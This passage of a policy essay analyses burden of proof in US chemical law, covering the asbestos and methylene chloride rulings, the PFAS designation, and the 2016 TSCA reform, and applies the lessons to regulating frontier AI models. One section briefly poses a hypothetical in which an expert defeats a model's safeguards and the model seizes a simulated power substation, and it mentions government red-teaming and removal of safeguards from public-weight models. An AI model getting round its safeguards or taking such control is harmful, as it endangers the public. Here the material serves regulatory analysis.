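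Even a regulator's power to gather information may need limits. Congress did not want companies to pay for expensive tests on a hunch. That concern is weaker for AI models, since officials can often run their own tests quickly. Security is a stronger concern, because a thief might steal the model from any outsider who has access to its source code or to a version without safeguards. The best way to reduce that risk is to control how testers get access, for example by having them work on the developer's machines. Requiring testers to prove a danger before they get access would do nothing to prevent theft, and would bring back the problem that left the EPA without data.

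## How much proof should a government need to stop a product?

A regulator that has its test results must still decide whether they justify restricting the product, and may have to defend that decision in court. Section 6 of the 1976 Act set the requirements for restricting chemicals already on sale, and the EPA seldom met them. GAO told Congress in 2009 that the agency had restricted only five existing chemicals since 1976. The five included the PCB family, which Congress had banned in the Act itself, and asbestos, though a federal court had thrown out most of the EPA's asbestos rule.

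The 1991 asbestos decision became the usual explanation for the EPA's inactivity. In September 2026 the same court cancelled another major restriction, on the solvent methylene chloride, even though Congress had rewritten section 6 in between. In both cases the judges objected that the EPA had not proved certain points, such as that milder measures would fail or that workers went without protective equipment. They did not conclude that either chemical was safe.

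### What the original section 6 demanded

Once the EPA had a reasonable basis for finding an unreasonable risk, it had to choose the "least burdensome" remedy that gave adequate protection. The permitted remedies ranged from warning labels to a total ban. If a company sued, the court had to strike down the rule unless "substantial evidence" in the agency's record supported it. The Fifth Circuit's asbestos decision, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), is the leading case on how these requirements applied together.

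The court read "unreasonable" as requiring the agency to weigh a rule's benefits against its harms, and it borrowed a formula from consumer-safety law. A rule is justified if the severity of the injury, multiplied by its likelihood, outweighs the harm the rule does to manufacturers and consumers. If *H* is the harm a dangerous product would do, *p* is the probability that the product is dangerous, and *C* is the harm done by a rule that prevents *H*, the agency may act when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

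Suppose a solvent will do $500 million of harm if it is as toxic as some studies suggest, and a ban would cost $50 million. A regulator could justify the ban if the probability that the solvent is that toxic were just over one in ten. For a warning label that cost $1 million and prevented half the harm, a probability of only one in 250 would be enough. A regulator can therefore have good grounds to act on a danger that probably doesn't exist, if the potential harm is large and the remedy is cheap.

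The formula sets how large a risk must be to justify stopping a product, and the standard of proof sets how well the agency must establish the risk's size. The two are easy to confuse, but an agency may have excellent evidence of a small risk or thin evidence of an enormous one.

"Substantial evidence" is a fairly low standard on paper, despite its name. It requires only evidence that a reasonable mind could accept as adequate, so a finding can pass even if the same record would support the opposite finding. It is still stricter than the "arbitrary and capricious" test that courts apply to most federal rules. Congress chose the stricter test for section 6 so that judges would look harder at what the EPA had done.

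The phrase "least burdensome" made the EPA's task much harder than either of the others. Suppose a chemical kills 100 people a year. Stricter workplace rules would cut that to 20 for $10 million, and a ban would cut it to zero for $60 million. The ban would save 20 more lives for an extra $50 million, or $2.5 million each, which many people would consider worth paying. But if 20 deaths a year counts as an acceptable risk, the agency has to choose the workplace rules. The court accepted this consequence, writing that the right choice under the Act might carry somewhat more risk than a costlier one.

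### Ten years of work on asbestos

Asbestos looked like the easiest chemical in the country to ban, because nobody seriously disputed that its dust causes lung cancer and another cancer, mesothelioma. The EPA announced its plans in 1979. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, the agency proposed a rule in 1986, and in 1989 it issued a final rule banning nearly all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would cost $450–800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money. That is roughly $2–5 million per life.

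Manufacturers sued. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion began by presuming the rule valid, so the companies had to show what was wrong with it. But the EPA still had to justify its finding that the products it banned "present an unreasonable risk, no matter how regulated". The last four words decided much of the case, because they required the agency to prove that the risk would still be unreasonable under other rules it had not written.

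The EPA compared a world with no new regulation to a world without asbestos manufacturing. It considered five versions of a ban that differed only in their dates. It rejected labels and stricter workplace controls without calculating how many lives they would save or what they would cost. It reasoned that no level of exposure to asbestos is free of risk, so anything short of a ban would leave some deaths. The court answered that Congress had not asked for zero risk. It said the agency could not "simply skip several rungs" on the way to a ban, and should have started with the mildest option and calculated the costs and benefits of each in turn.

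Section 6 listed seven kinds of remedy, so taken literally, this would require 140 comparisons for a rule on 20 products, and more if remedies could be combined. Many of the comparisons would be quick, because some remedies clearly wouldn't work, such as a label on a buried water pipe. But the EPA would have to put even the obvious comparisons on the record, where a company could dispute them.

The court also examined the rule product by product. The table gives the EPA's estimates for four products over the 13 years the agency studied.

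| Product | Deaths avoided | Cost of the ban | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement pipe | About 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

These figures differ greatly from the average for the whole rule, because brakes and similar products accounted for more than 100 of the 148 lives. Averaging in the inexpensive ban on brakes made the expensive ban on shingles look reasonable. The court was right on this point, because the EPA could have left shingles out and saved at least $23 million while giving up a third of one life.

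The calculations behind the table also had two errors. The EPA discounted lives from the date when a worker breathed the dust, though the cancer might appear decades later. At 3% a year, a death 30 years from now counts as about 0.4 of a death today, so this choice can more than double the apparent benefit. The agency also counted only the lives its rule would save before 2000 and called the rest "unquantified benefits". A worker who was 20 when the rule was issued would still have been at risk more than thirty years after the EPA stopped counting. The two errors have opposite effects, so the true cost per life could have been higher or lower than the table suggests. The court said that unquantified benefits could decide a close case but could not justify a ban whose measured costs were far higher than its measured benefits.

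### Could a ban on asbestos kill people?

The companies' best argument was about the brakes on older cars. Manufacturers had already designed most new cars to run on brakes without asbestos, but older cars had brakes built around its resistance to heat, and their owners would have to fit asbestos-free replacements. A study the EPA had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers left it unclear whether these replacements would be safe. If they worked even slightly worse, the extra road deaths could outnumber the cancers avoided. The EPA had not examined this risk, and said that the government's highway safety agency would soon regulate the new brakes.

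The court called the brake studies the EPA's most impressive work and said it would have been tempted to uphold the ban on brakes if the companies had disputed only the numbers. It also thought a ban for new vehicles looked reasonable. But it rejected the ban on brakes because the agency had ignored credible evidence about the substitutes and skipped the milder remedies.

The pipe ban raised a similar problem, because one likely substitute was PVC, a plastic made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. The EPA had elsewhere estimated that PVC plants might cause as many as 20 cancer deaths a year, and the court set this against the three or four lives the ban would save over 13 years. The comparison is unfair, since the estimate covered all PVC production, which the ban would have increased by only some fraction. But the EPA was the party that could have calculated that fraction, and it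 had not tried.

The court divided the burden of production sensibly for substitutes. The EPA did not have to find and test every possible replacement for asbestos, but once a company produced credible evidence that a likely replacement was dangerous, the agency had to weigh it. The court made no such division for milder remedies, and expected the EPA to investigate labels and workplace controls even if no one had shown that they might be enough.

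The court also refused to let the EPA shift the burden of persuasion indirectly. The agency had banned some products that had no substitute, on the theory that a ban would push companies to invent one. Companies that failed could apply for a waiver, which the EPA argued would leave them in the same position as before the ban. The court pointed out that a company seeking a waiver would have to convince the agency, even though the burden of persuasion had been on the agency before the ban.

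The court threw out nearly the whole rule, leaving mainly a ban on new uses of asbestos and on a few products that nobody was making any more. GAO found that the EPA completed no action to ban or limit a toxic chemical under section 6 in the next 18 years. Rothschild (2024) writes in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* that people long regarded the Act as a dead letter.

It is harder to say how much of this the court caused. The judges had sent the rule back for reconsideration, explained in some detail what was missing, and strongly hinted that they would accept a ban on asbestos in new brakes. The EPA could have saved most of the lives by filling the gaps for brakes alone, but it never did. Perhaps its officials expected to lose again, or had better uses for their staff after ten years. Either way, a legal test can keep an agency from acting after a court has ruled against it only once.

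### Methylene chloride, 35 years later

The EPA's next big defeat came under the amended Act, from which Congress had removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016. It concerned methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers and adhesives. The solvent can cause cancer and damage the brain, and its fumes have killed workers and consumers. In May 2024 the EPA banned 40 of the 53 uses it had identified and put strict limits on the other 13, including a cap on workers' exposure of 2 parts per million in air, averaged over eight hours. The limit set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, was 25 parts per million.

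In *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, decided on September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated (cancelled) the rule. Bergeson & Campbell's *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (2026), a law-firm memorandum, explains that the court also vacated the finding of unreasonable risk on which the rule was based. The EPA therefore has to show again that the solvent is dangerous enough to regulate, and justify its choice of remedy again. The court rejected a challenge from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wanted a stricter rule.

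*Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) sets out the court's main objections. The EPA had found that the chemical as a whole posed an unreasonable risk, but the court held that the Act requires a separate finding for each use. The Act also allows restrictions only "to the extent necessary" to deal with that risk. The court thought the EPA had come too close to blanket bans and near-zero exposure without showing that every use required them. It also asked why the workplace limits had to be so far below OSHA's.

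The 1976 Act included the words "to the extent necessary" just before "least burdensome". Congress deleted "least burdensome" but kept "to the extent necessary", which a court can still use to impose some of the same requirements. If a rule may go only as far as necessary, someone has to show that a less restrictive rule would not be enough, and after *East Fork* the EPA again has that burden.

The other objection was that the EPA had estimated the risk to workers as if none of them wore protective equipment. The court held that substantial evidence did not support this assumption, and that it conflicted with OSHA's standards and the EPA's own past practice. Manufacturers had made a similar argument about gloves in the 1988 case on 2-ethylhexanoic acid, and lost. But in that case the EPA wanted only to order tests, so it was enough to show that the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk.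 To restrict methylene chloride, the EPA had to show that the solvent "presents" such a risk. This difference in the statute's wording largely explains why the two cases ended differently.

Bergeson (2026) and Toxic-Free Future (2026) both fairly describe the court's methylene chloride ruling. In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson concludes that the EPA needs a strong record and cannot dismiss inconvenient evidence without good reason. Toxic-Free Future objects in *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger* that the court has sent the agency back to the beginning after 12 years of work.

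One reason *East Fork* is a weaker precedent than it looks is that the EPA had partly switched sides. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reports that under the new administration the agency told the court it would no longer defend two of its positions at the hearing, the whole-chemical finding and the assumption about protective equipment. A brief from the New York Attorney General (2025) and other states had supported the rule, but judges tend to listen most closely to the agency that wrote it. At the hearing, the judges asked about the policies the EPA had abandoned.

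Second, proving the risk use by use may not narrow the rule much. The EPA had already assessed the uses one by one in 2020, during President Trump's first term, and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the 53. If the agency wanted to ban most of them again, it could start from those findings.

Asbestos is also back before the same court. In 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type still imported into the United States. Gelman (2026), in *Asbestos at the Fifth Circuit*, reports that the judges heard challenges to the ban from both the chemical industry and a public health association on June 1, 2026.

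### When "may" is enough

Four weeks before *East Fork*, the EPA won a clear victory under a different law in the D.C. Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce v. EPA* (2026). The Superfund law, which governs the cleanup of polluted sites, lets the EPA list a substance as hazardous if its release "may present substantial danger". In 2024 the agency listed PFOA and PFOS, the two best-known PFAS, and seven industry groups sued.

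According to *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Designation of PFOA and PFOS* (Leopold, Phillips and colleagues, 2026), the challengers' main argument was that the word "may" in the law required the EPA to be certain that a release would cause harm. The court consulted dictionaries from the time when Congress passed the law and found that "may" expresses possibility. The danger must be "serious and real, not hypothesized", and the EPA had peer-reviewed studies to show that it was. The court also accepted the agency's estimate of the costs, although nobody could know in advance how many sites would need cleaning or who would pay. The EPA had admitted this uncertainty and explained how it dealt with it.

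The decision carries extra weight because, as Jaffe (2026) notes in *EPA Still Has Authority to Regulate in the Face of Uncertainty*, the panel was unanimous and included Neomi Rao, one of the appellate judges most sceptical of regulation. Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* adds that the judges interpreted the statute without deferring to the EPA. Courts have had to do this since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Legislators can therefore no longer count on a friendly agency to fill in a vague phrase, and should write "may" if they want a regulator to act on a possibility.

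The scope of "may" is still uncertain. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the court did not define the limits of "substantial danger", because the industry groups had not disputed that PFOA and PFOS could meet it. A case about a chemical with only two worrying studies would be a better test of the standard.

The wording also doesn't account for the whole difference between the two cases. The D.C. Circuit applied the more lenient "arbitrary and capricious" test. The EPA's new leadership had reviewed the PFAS listing in 2025 and decided to keep it, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records, so the agency defended its own work in court. The consequences differed too. Companies must report spills of more than a pound and may have to pay for cleanups, but the listing does not ban making or selling the two chemicals. It seems natural to require less proof to make a company clean up than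 to close its product line.

### Should judges be so demanding?

The case for strict court review is stronger than the EPA's critics usually admit. Brakes are the clearest example. The EPA had spent ten years trying to prevent deaths from asbestos, but it had not checked whether its rule would cause deaths on the road. This came to light only because of hostile companies and a sceptical court. Officials who work on one danger for years can easily lose sight of others.

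Money spent on a tiny risk also can't be spent on a larger one. Nakayama (1992), writing soon after the asbestos decision, cites a judge's complaint in an earlier EPA case that $7.6 million and 150 staff-years had gone into preventing one cancer death every 13 years. Strict review forces an agency to notice such a mismatch between spending and risk before it acts.

Companies also need protection from a government that changes its mind or acts for bad reasons. The EPA took three different views of methylene chloride, in 2020, 2024 and 2025. Requiring an agency to support every change with evidence, including the repeal of a rule, makes it harder for a new administration to punish or favour a firm.

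The most serious problem on the other side is that courts see only one kind of mistake. If the EPA bans something harmless, the manufacturer sues and a judge examines the evidence. But when the agency leaves something deadly on sale, there is no rule for a judge to review, and the people who die usually do not know the cause. Over time, an agency learns to fear banning harmless products because those bans get it taken to court. The EPA's record after 1991 fits this explanation, but it also fits others.

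A demanding standard of proof also rewards companies for withholding information. After *East Fork*, the EPA has to find out whether workers wear respirators or risk losing its rule, and a manufacturer that already knows has little reason to tell the agency.

The EPA's trouble in *Corrosion Proof Fittings* came mostly from what it had to prove, rather than how strong the proof had to be. Requiring substantial evidence that asbestos is dangerous did no harm, since the agency had plenty. But the agency also had to rule out every milder remedy. A legislature could keep strict review of the danger and give companies the burden of production on remedies, much as the court did with substitutes. A company that thinks a label or a filter would be enough would have to offer some evidence that it works, and the agency would then have to answer. The company would pay for a study it is better placed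 to run, and the agency could no longer lose because of an alternative that nobody had proposed.

### The same test result under four statutes

The choice of words could matter even more for AI, because the evidence is likely to be less settled than it was for asbestos. Suppose an expert spends two days defeating a new model's safeguards, and government testers then get the model to take control of a simulated power substation in 3 of 40 attempts. The government wants to hold back the release, but the developer says its monitoring would catch anyone who tried this in real life. The table shows the likely outcome under each of four phrases from chemical and Superfund law.

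| What the statute asks | What the government must show | Does the hold survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The model "may present substantial danger" | A real possibility of serious harm, with evidence | Probably |
| The model "presents or will present an unreasonable risk" | Also, how likely real attackers are to succeed, and that this outweighs the model's value | Doubtful |
| The same, with the "least burdensome" remedy | Also, that monitoring, vetted users or fewer tools would leave too much risk | Probably not |
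| The developer must satisfy officials that there is no unreasonable risk | Little; the developer has to explain the three successes | Yes, until it does |

The objection about protective equipment also applies to AI models, whose safeguards serve the same purpose as gloves and a respirator. If a regulator tests a model with the safeguards switched off and treats the result as the risk to the public, a developer will say the regulator has assumed the worst without evidence, as the EPA did with methylene chloride. Regulators can answer this more easily than the EPA could. They can try to break the safeguards and report how long it took, as the American and British institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. For a model with public weights, they can also show that users can remove the safeguards altogether.

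The demand for a separate finding on each use would be harder to meet for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses as the EPA could list 53 uses of methylene chloride. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can block some requests and allow others, so a court could reasonably expect the regulator to consider a partial restriction. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer block dangerous requests, and the regulator has to approve or refuse the model as a whole. If legislators want officials to be able to judge a model by its most dangerous plausible use, a statute on AI should say so. Otherwise, a court that read the statute as the Fifth Circuit read the amended Act might ask for findings that nobody could complete.

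Developers would also make the argument about substitutes. If the government holds back one model, customers may switch to a rival with weaker safeguards or to a foreign one with public weights, and sometimes the public will be no safer as a result. Under the approach the court took to brakes and pipe, a developer would have to present credible evidence about the rival model, and the government would have to consider it. That seems right for AI too, provided that a developer cannot win simply by pointing out that other models exist.

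### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had at least five proposals on frontier AI. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff had a bill called MONITOR, and Representative Lori Trahan had revised one called FRONTIER. Another bill combined an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to a model, and a Senate draft relied on a duty of care. None was law, and any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

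A duty of care and a period of official access would allocate the burden of proof differently. Courts usually understand a duty of care to require the precautions that a reasonable company would take. The company does its own testing and is normally free to release the product. If someone later claims that it was careless, that person or the government has to prove it, usually by showing that it is more likely than not. The prospect of a large judgment may still lead a developer to test before release. That prospect is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, because the victims could not collect most of what a court awarded them.

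A right to 45 days of access determines who tests a model and for how long. That is half the 90 days the EPA had to review a new chemical, but testers who can use the model itself will learn more in 45 days than the EPA could from a form with no data attached. What happens after the 45 days depends on what else the testers are allowed to do. If they can only write a report, the developer can release the model whatever they found. If they can block the release, everything in the table above becomes relevant, starting with whether they must show that the model is dangerous or only that it may be.

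Requiring approval before release, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in December as the aim of one Senate bill, would reverse the default. A developer whose model was refused would have to sue, and if the statute made the developer prove safety, the government could defend its refusal in court by pointing to a gap in the developer's evidence, without needing substantial evidence of danger. The clause that assigns the burden of proof may therefore matter more than which body does the testing.

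Slow courts would be a problem for any of these designs. The Fifth Circuit took two years and four months to decide whether the methylene chloride rule would stand. A frontier model, unlike a solvent, may be obsolete after such a wait. If a hold on release stays in force during a lawsuit, the government wins in practice even when its evidence is poor. If a judge suspends the hold until the case is over, the developer wins, and for a model with public weights it wins permanently. Congress could give the court a deadline of a few weeks, as it sometimes does for urgent cases. It should also say whether the model stays off the market in the meantime, because that interim rule will decide the outcome for most models.

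## What did the 2016 reform change, and did it work?

In June 2016 Congress passed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which amended almost every provision of the chemicals law that had frustrated the EPA. New chemicals could no longer go on sale just because the EPA had not objected in time, and the EPA had to review existing chemicals on a schedule. Ten years later, the EPA makes a judgment on every new chemical, but it has missed most of its deadlines, and hundreds of companies are waiting for an answer.

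### What Congress rewrote

| Issue | 1976 Act | Since June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| New chemicals | The maker could start after 90 days unless the EPA acted | The maker must wait until the EPA makes a finding on risk |
| Too little information about a new chemical | The EPA could propose limits | The EPA must limit or ban the chemical by order |
| Tests | Only by rule, after a finding of possible risk or wide exposure | Also by order, when the EPA needs the information for a review |
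| Existing chemicals | No duty to review any | At least 20 under review at a time, with three years for each and a possible six more months |
| Judging risk | The EPA weighed risk against cost | Risk alone; costs count only in choosing the restriction |
| Choosing a restriction | The least burdensome that gave adequate protection | Whatever is necessary to end the unreasonable risk |
| Fees | Small and capped | Up to a quarter of the cost of running the law |
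| Confidentiality claims | No expiry date | Most lapse after ten years unless the company renews and justifies them |

The first row reverses the default, and the second also moves most of the burden of persuasion. According to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency must now make one of five findings on every notice, and a company can sell without restrictions only if the EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". The other four findings are that the chemical presents such a risk, that it may present one, that the information is insufficient, and that production and exposure will be substantial.

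Suppose the evidence on a new solvent is evenly balanced. Before 2016, the EPA would often have dropped the case, and the company would have started production on day 91. Now an even chance of harm means the solvent "may" present an unreasonable risk, so the EPA has to issue an order restricting it.

For existing chemicals, Congress separated two steps that the old law had combined. The EPA first decides whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable, ignoring cost but considering people who are especially exposed or vulnerable, such as workers. If the risk is unreasonable, the agency must write a rule to end it, and it considers costs only when writing that rule.

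Congress did not require a minimum set of data, so a company can still file a notice without having run any toxicity tests, though the EPA can demand them during the review. Congress also told the EPA to reduce testing on vertebrate animals, a goal that would have been hard to reconcile with requiring a standard set of toxicity tests.

The reform therefore left the burden of production largely where it had been. The EPA's scientists had to make a formal finding on every chemical, often with no more data than they had in 1996, and could no longer allow a doubtful one by taking no action.

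### A 90-day deadline that the EPA rarely meets

GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) shows how long the agency took to review premanufacture notices after the reform.

| Year the EPA finished the review | Within 90 days | 91 to 180 days | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 40% | 53% |
| 2018 | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| 2019 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| 2020 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| 2021 | 6% | 24% | 71% |
| 2022, to mid-May | 0% | 10% | 90% |

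There has been little sign of improvement since. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a web page by the industry's main trade association, counted 453 new chemicals under review on May 28, 2026. Of these, 416 had waited more than 90 days and 307 more than a year. Bergeson & Campbell report that the EPA received 154 notices and completed 135 in fiscal year 2025. At that pace, it would need more than three years to clear the queue even if it received no new notices.

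EPA officials told GAO that they had not missed the deadline except in 22 cases, which they attributed to data-entry errors. The agency's regulations let a company voluntarily suspend the 90-day clock, and almost every company with a slow review had done so. A company has good reason to agree, because if it refuses, the EPA can find its information insufficient and issue an order, which is usually worse than waiting. The Act makes the EPA refund the company's fee if it misses the deadline. But the EPA cannot miss the deadline while the clock is suspended, so the deadline puts very little pressure on the agency.

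Companies cause some of the delay. On April 1, 2025, 136 of the EPA's 427 pending notices were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. Companies also send information late, and the EPA then has to redo its calculations. In the six months before that date, 80 of the 258 risk assessments it completed were rework.

The EPA now issues about as many formal determinations as it did before the 2016 reform. The agency says its workload increased about fivefold because it used to make determinations on only 20% of notices and now makes them on all, but companies file fewer notices than they did. Before 2016 they usually filed at least 600 a year, so 20% came to at least 120 determinations. In fiscal year 2025 the EPA made 114. It probably has to do more work on each one, though, and it is still dealing with a backlog from the first two years after the reform, when filings were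 much higher.

Filings fell most sharply in fiscal year 2019, when the EPA received 178 valid premanufacture notices, down from 371 the year before. That fiscal year began in October 2018, the month the EPA finalized its new fees. Some companies may have filed early to avoid the fees, and others may have decided that a marginal chemical was no longer worth the money. The fees are therefore a likely reason for the decline, along with slow and strict reviews.

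Companies can also get a faster review by asking for a low-volume exemption if they will make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year. The EPA's rules allow 30 days for this review. Exemption requests of all kinds now make up more than half of applications. The EPA has had more success speeding up exemption reviews, and EPA (2025) announced that it had finished risk assessments for 106 low-volume requests in two months.

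Some signs suggest that the EPA also handles recent notices faster. Bergeson & Campbell calculated that the 18 determinations the EPA made in fiscal year 2025 on notices received that same year took less than six months on average, compared with several years for the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any notice received and decided within one fiscal year must have had a fairly quick review, while the slow ones from 2025 are still pending.

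### How many new chemicals does the EPA restrict?

A commonly quoted figure is that the EPA has restricted 85% of new chemicals since the reform. It comes from Richard Engler's own count, which he presented to a Senate committee in March 2026 (*Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, 2026). Engler is a chemist who spent 17 years at the EPA and now works for a firm that advises chemical companies. Data that the EPA gave GAO lead to a very different figure for some years.

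| Year | Restricted, from EPA data in GAO's report | Restricted, by Engler's count |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% | 88% |
| 2018 | 73% | 88% |
| 2019 | 18% | 81% |
| 2020 | 45% | 90% |
| 2021 | 58% | 68% |

Significant new use rules probably explain the difference between the two counts. The EPA sometimes finds that a chemical is "not likely" to be dangerous as its maker plans to use it, and then issues one of these rules to cover other uses. GAO's table lists such a chemical as unrestricted, while Engler seems to count it as restricted. The EPA evidently did this often in 2019.

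Both ways of counting are defensible. GAO's figures are better for judging whether the maker could carry out its plan, and Engler's for judging how often the EPA left a new chemical entirely free of special rules.

According to GAO, the share of new chemicals the EPA restricted fell from 73% in 2018 to 18% in 2019, even though Congress did not amend the test in between. This matters for anyone drafting a similar law, because a duty to make a finding guarantees that officials will decide but leaves them a great deal of freedom over what they decide.

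From the reform to April 2025, the EPA made about 1,800 determinations on new chemicals and blocked only 23 products, either outright or until tests were done. The Fifth Circuit later overturned nine of those blocks, ruling that the EPA could not treat Inhance's fluorination process as new. But companies withdrew another 466 notices. Engler says they often did so because the EPA had proposed restrictions that made the chemical commercially worthless, so some of those withdrawals were in effect refusals.

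### Old chemicals, on a schedule

The reform required the EPA to start with ten existing chemicals, including asbestos and methylene chloride, and to evaluate their risks by June 2020. If the agency found an unreasonable risk, it had to issue a final rule within two years of finishing the evaluation. It completed one evaluation on time and the other nine two to seven months late. That is a respectable record for an agency that had restricted only five existing chemicals in the previous forty years.

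The rules took much longer. All ten should have been final by January 2023. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) shows that by late June 2026 the EPA had finalized five, proposed three and not yet proposed the other two. Companies or advocacy groups had challenged all five finalized rules in court, and the EPA was reconsidering parts of three of them. In September the Fifth Circuit cancelled the methylene chloride rule.

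The EPA chose the next 20 chemicals in December 2019, which gave it until June 2023 at the latest to evaluate them. By June 2026 it had finished ten. It had promised a court to finish the other ten by December 31, 2026, but had published drafts for only three of them.

Policy changes caused part of the delay in the rules. In 2021, under a new administration, the EPA reopened its first ten evaluations to make the two changes, on protective equipment and whole-chemical findings, that the Fifth Circuit later rejected in the methylene chloride case. Officials told GAO that the changes would make the rules more protective and easier to defend in court.

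Even if the EPA met every deadline, reviewing 20 chemicals every three years would not end the exemption that Congress gave existing chemicals in 1976. The EPA's inventory listed about 42,000 chemicals in active use in 2022, and reviewing them all at that rate would take more than 6,000 years. The schedule makes sense only if the EPA reviews the worst chemicals first and most of the others are harmless.

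Deadlines have still been useful, because people outside the agency can enforce them. Before 2016, nobody could sue the EPA for failing to evaluate an old chemical by a certain date. A community group's lawsuit led to the court-approved promise to finish the remaining evaluations in 2026, and in April 2026 an asbestos victims' organization sued over a late rule on asbestos in existing buildings and products.

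In one case, the amended law also made the EPA justify leaving a danger unregulated. Congress had told the agency to restrict certain long-lasting chemicals that build up in living things. The EPA's 2024 rule on one of them, a flame retardant called decaBDE, didn't cover releases into wastewater, sewage sludge and landfills. In May 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit sent the rule back because the EPA lacked substantial evidence for those omissions. The EPA had lost the asbestos and methylene chloride cases for regulating too much, but the decaBDE case shows that courts can also reject a rule for regulating too little if the statute makes regulation the default and requires evidence for exceptions.

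### Can the EPA now order a test?

The reform let the EPA order tests whenever it needs the information to evaluate a chemical, without the findings and rulemaking that section 4 previously required. Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA's Chemical Test Authority* (2024) reports that the EPA lost in the first court opinion on the new power.

The case concerned 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid that factories use to make other chemicals and one of the 20 chemicals the EPA had chosen for evaluation. The agency had some data on how a single dose affected chick embryos but none on how long-term exposure affected birds, so in March 2022 it ordered seven companies to feed the chemical to bobwhite quail and study their reproduction. The companies' trade group, the Vinyl Institute, agreed to run the tests but asked a court to cancel the order.

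In July 2024, the D.C. Circuit cancelled the EPA's testing order in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Henderson, 2024). The reform lets the EPA order tests without first making a rule, but the agency must publish a statement explaining why it needs the information, how it used what it already knew and why it needs to test on animals. It must also consider what the tests would cost and whether laboratories are available. The court held that the EPA needed substantial evidence for each of these points, and that the evidence had to be public when the agency issued the order.

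The EPA had done most of the work but had not published it. The order mentioned long-term studies on mammals without saying why they could not stand in for studies on birds. An EPA official later told the court that the anatomy and physiology of birds and mammals differ too much. The order also said that no alternative to animal testing was available. Only the agency's internal files showed which computer models it had considered, and its lawyers told the court why those models were unsuitable. One model could predict harm to aquatic species but not to birds. The estimated cost of the test, $288,283, was in an unpublished spreadsheet. The court refused to consider the unpublished files or the later explanations. Even the internal files contained nothing on whether laboratories would be available.

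On the substance, the EPA won the most important argument. The Vinyl Institute said the agency should have shown that birds were exposed to potentially toxic amounts of the chemical. The court said this argument "reverses the TSCA's allocation of burdens", because makers are responsible for developing data. It also held that the "more-than-theoretical" test from the 1988 case on 2-ethylhexanoic acid does not apply to the new orders, and that the EPA could choose an order simply because it was faster than a rule. One of the three judges did not join the parts of the opinion on exposure and speed.

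So the circularity is gone, at least in this court, but the EPA now has to do a good deal of paperwork. It could meet the court's demands by publishing a few more pages with each test order. In practice, it has issued fewer orders. Beveridge & Diamond report that the EPA had issued none between October 2024 and June 2026, and expected none until companies hand over existing studies in 2027. Six and a half years after choosing 1,1,2-trichloroethane for evaluation, the agency still had not published a draft.

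If a law let officials order tests of AI models, they would find the same requirement harder to meet. The EPA had no strong reason to keep its bird studies secret. An AI regulator might want a test because of a classified report about a cyberattack, or because another company's model had shown a dangerous ability that officials did not want to publicize. A court applying the *Vinyl Institute* rule would ignore any evidence the regulator had kept out of the public record. The statute should therefore say which reasons officials must publish and let judges see the rest in private.

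### "Not likely" or "may"?

The main dispute over new chemicals in 2026 was how certain the EPA must be before it clears one. The Act requires the agency to restrict a chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk and allows it to clear one that is "not likely to present" such a risk. Many chemicals fit both descriptions, such as one with a one-in-twenty chance of causing serious harm.

The EPA resolves the overlap in favour of restriction. Beveridge & Diamond count only 13 "not likely" findings in the first half of 2026, including two for genetically modified microbes. The agency found that every other product it ruled on may present an unreasonable risk.

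Engler, who testified for a coalition of chemical companies, told senators that the EPA now restricts any substance unless its hazard to both health and the environment is low, however small the exposure. One client had developed a biodegradable laundry ingredient from plant material. The EPA's only concern was harm to fish, and it found no risk even in its own worst-case calculations. The company showed that exceeding the agency's threshold would require putting seven times its annual output through one known site. The EPA restricted the ingredient anyway because "somebody could" exceed the threshold one day.

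According to Engler, even mild restrictions drive customers away because they require record-keeping, and missing records can cost a company nearly $50,000 a day even if nobody was harmed. The customers then stay with an older and sometimes more dangerous product that has no such rules.

An advocate chose these examples, and the EPA has an answer to part of the complaint. Once a chemical is on the inventory, other companies can make it, so the agency has to consider more than the first maker's plans. It could often do that with a significant new use rule that doesn't restrict those plans, as it apparently did in 2019.

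Engler's point about testing is harder to answer. If the EPA restricts every chemical with more than a low hazard, a company with thorough studies gets much the same result as a company with none. Engler says clients avoid testing because it neither shortens the review nor prevents the restriction. Putting the burden of persuasion on companies should encourage them to produce evidence, but only if good evidence can change the outcome.

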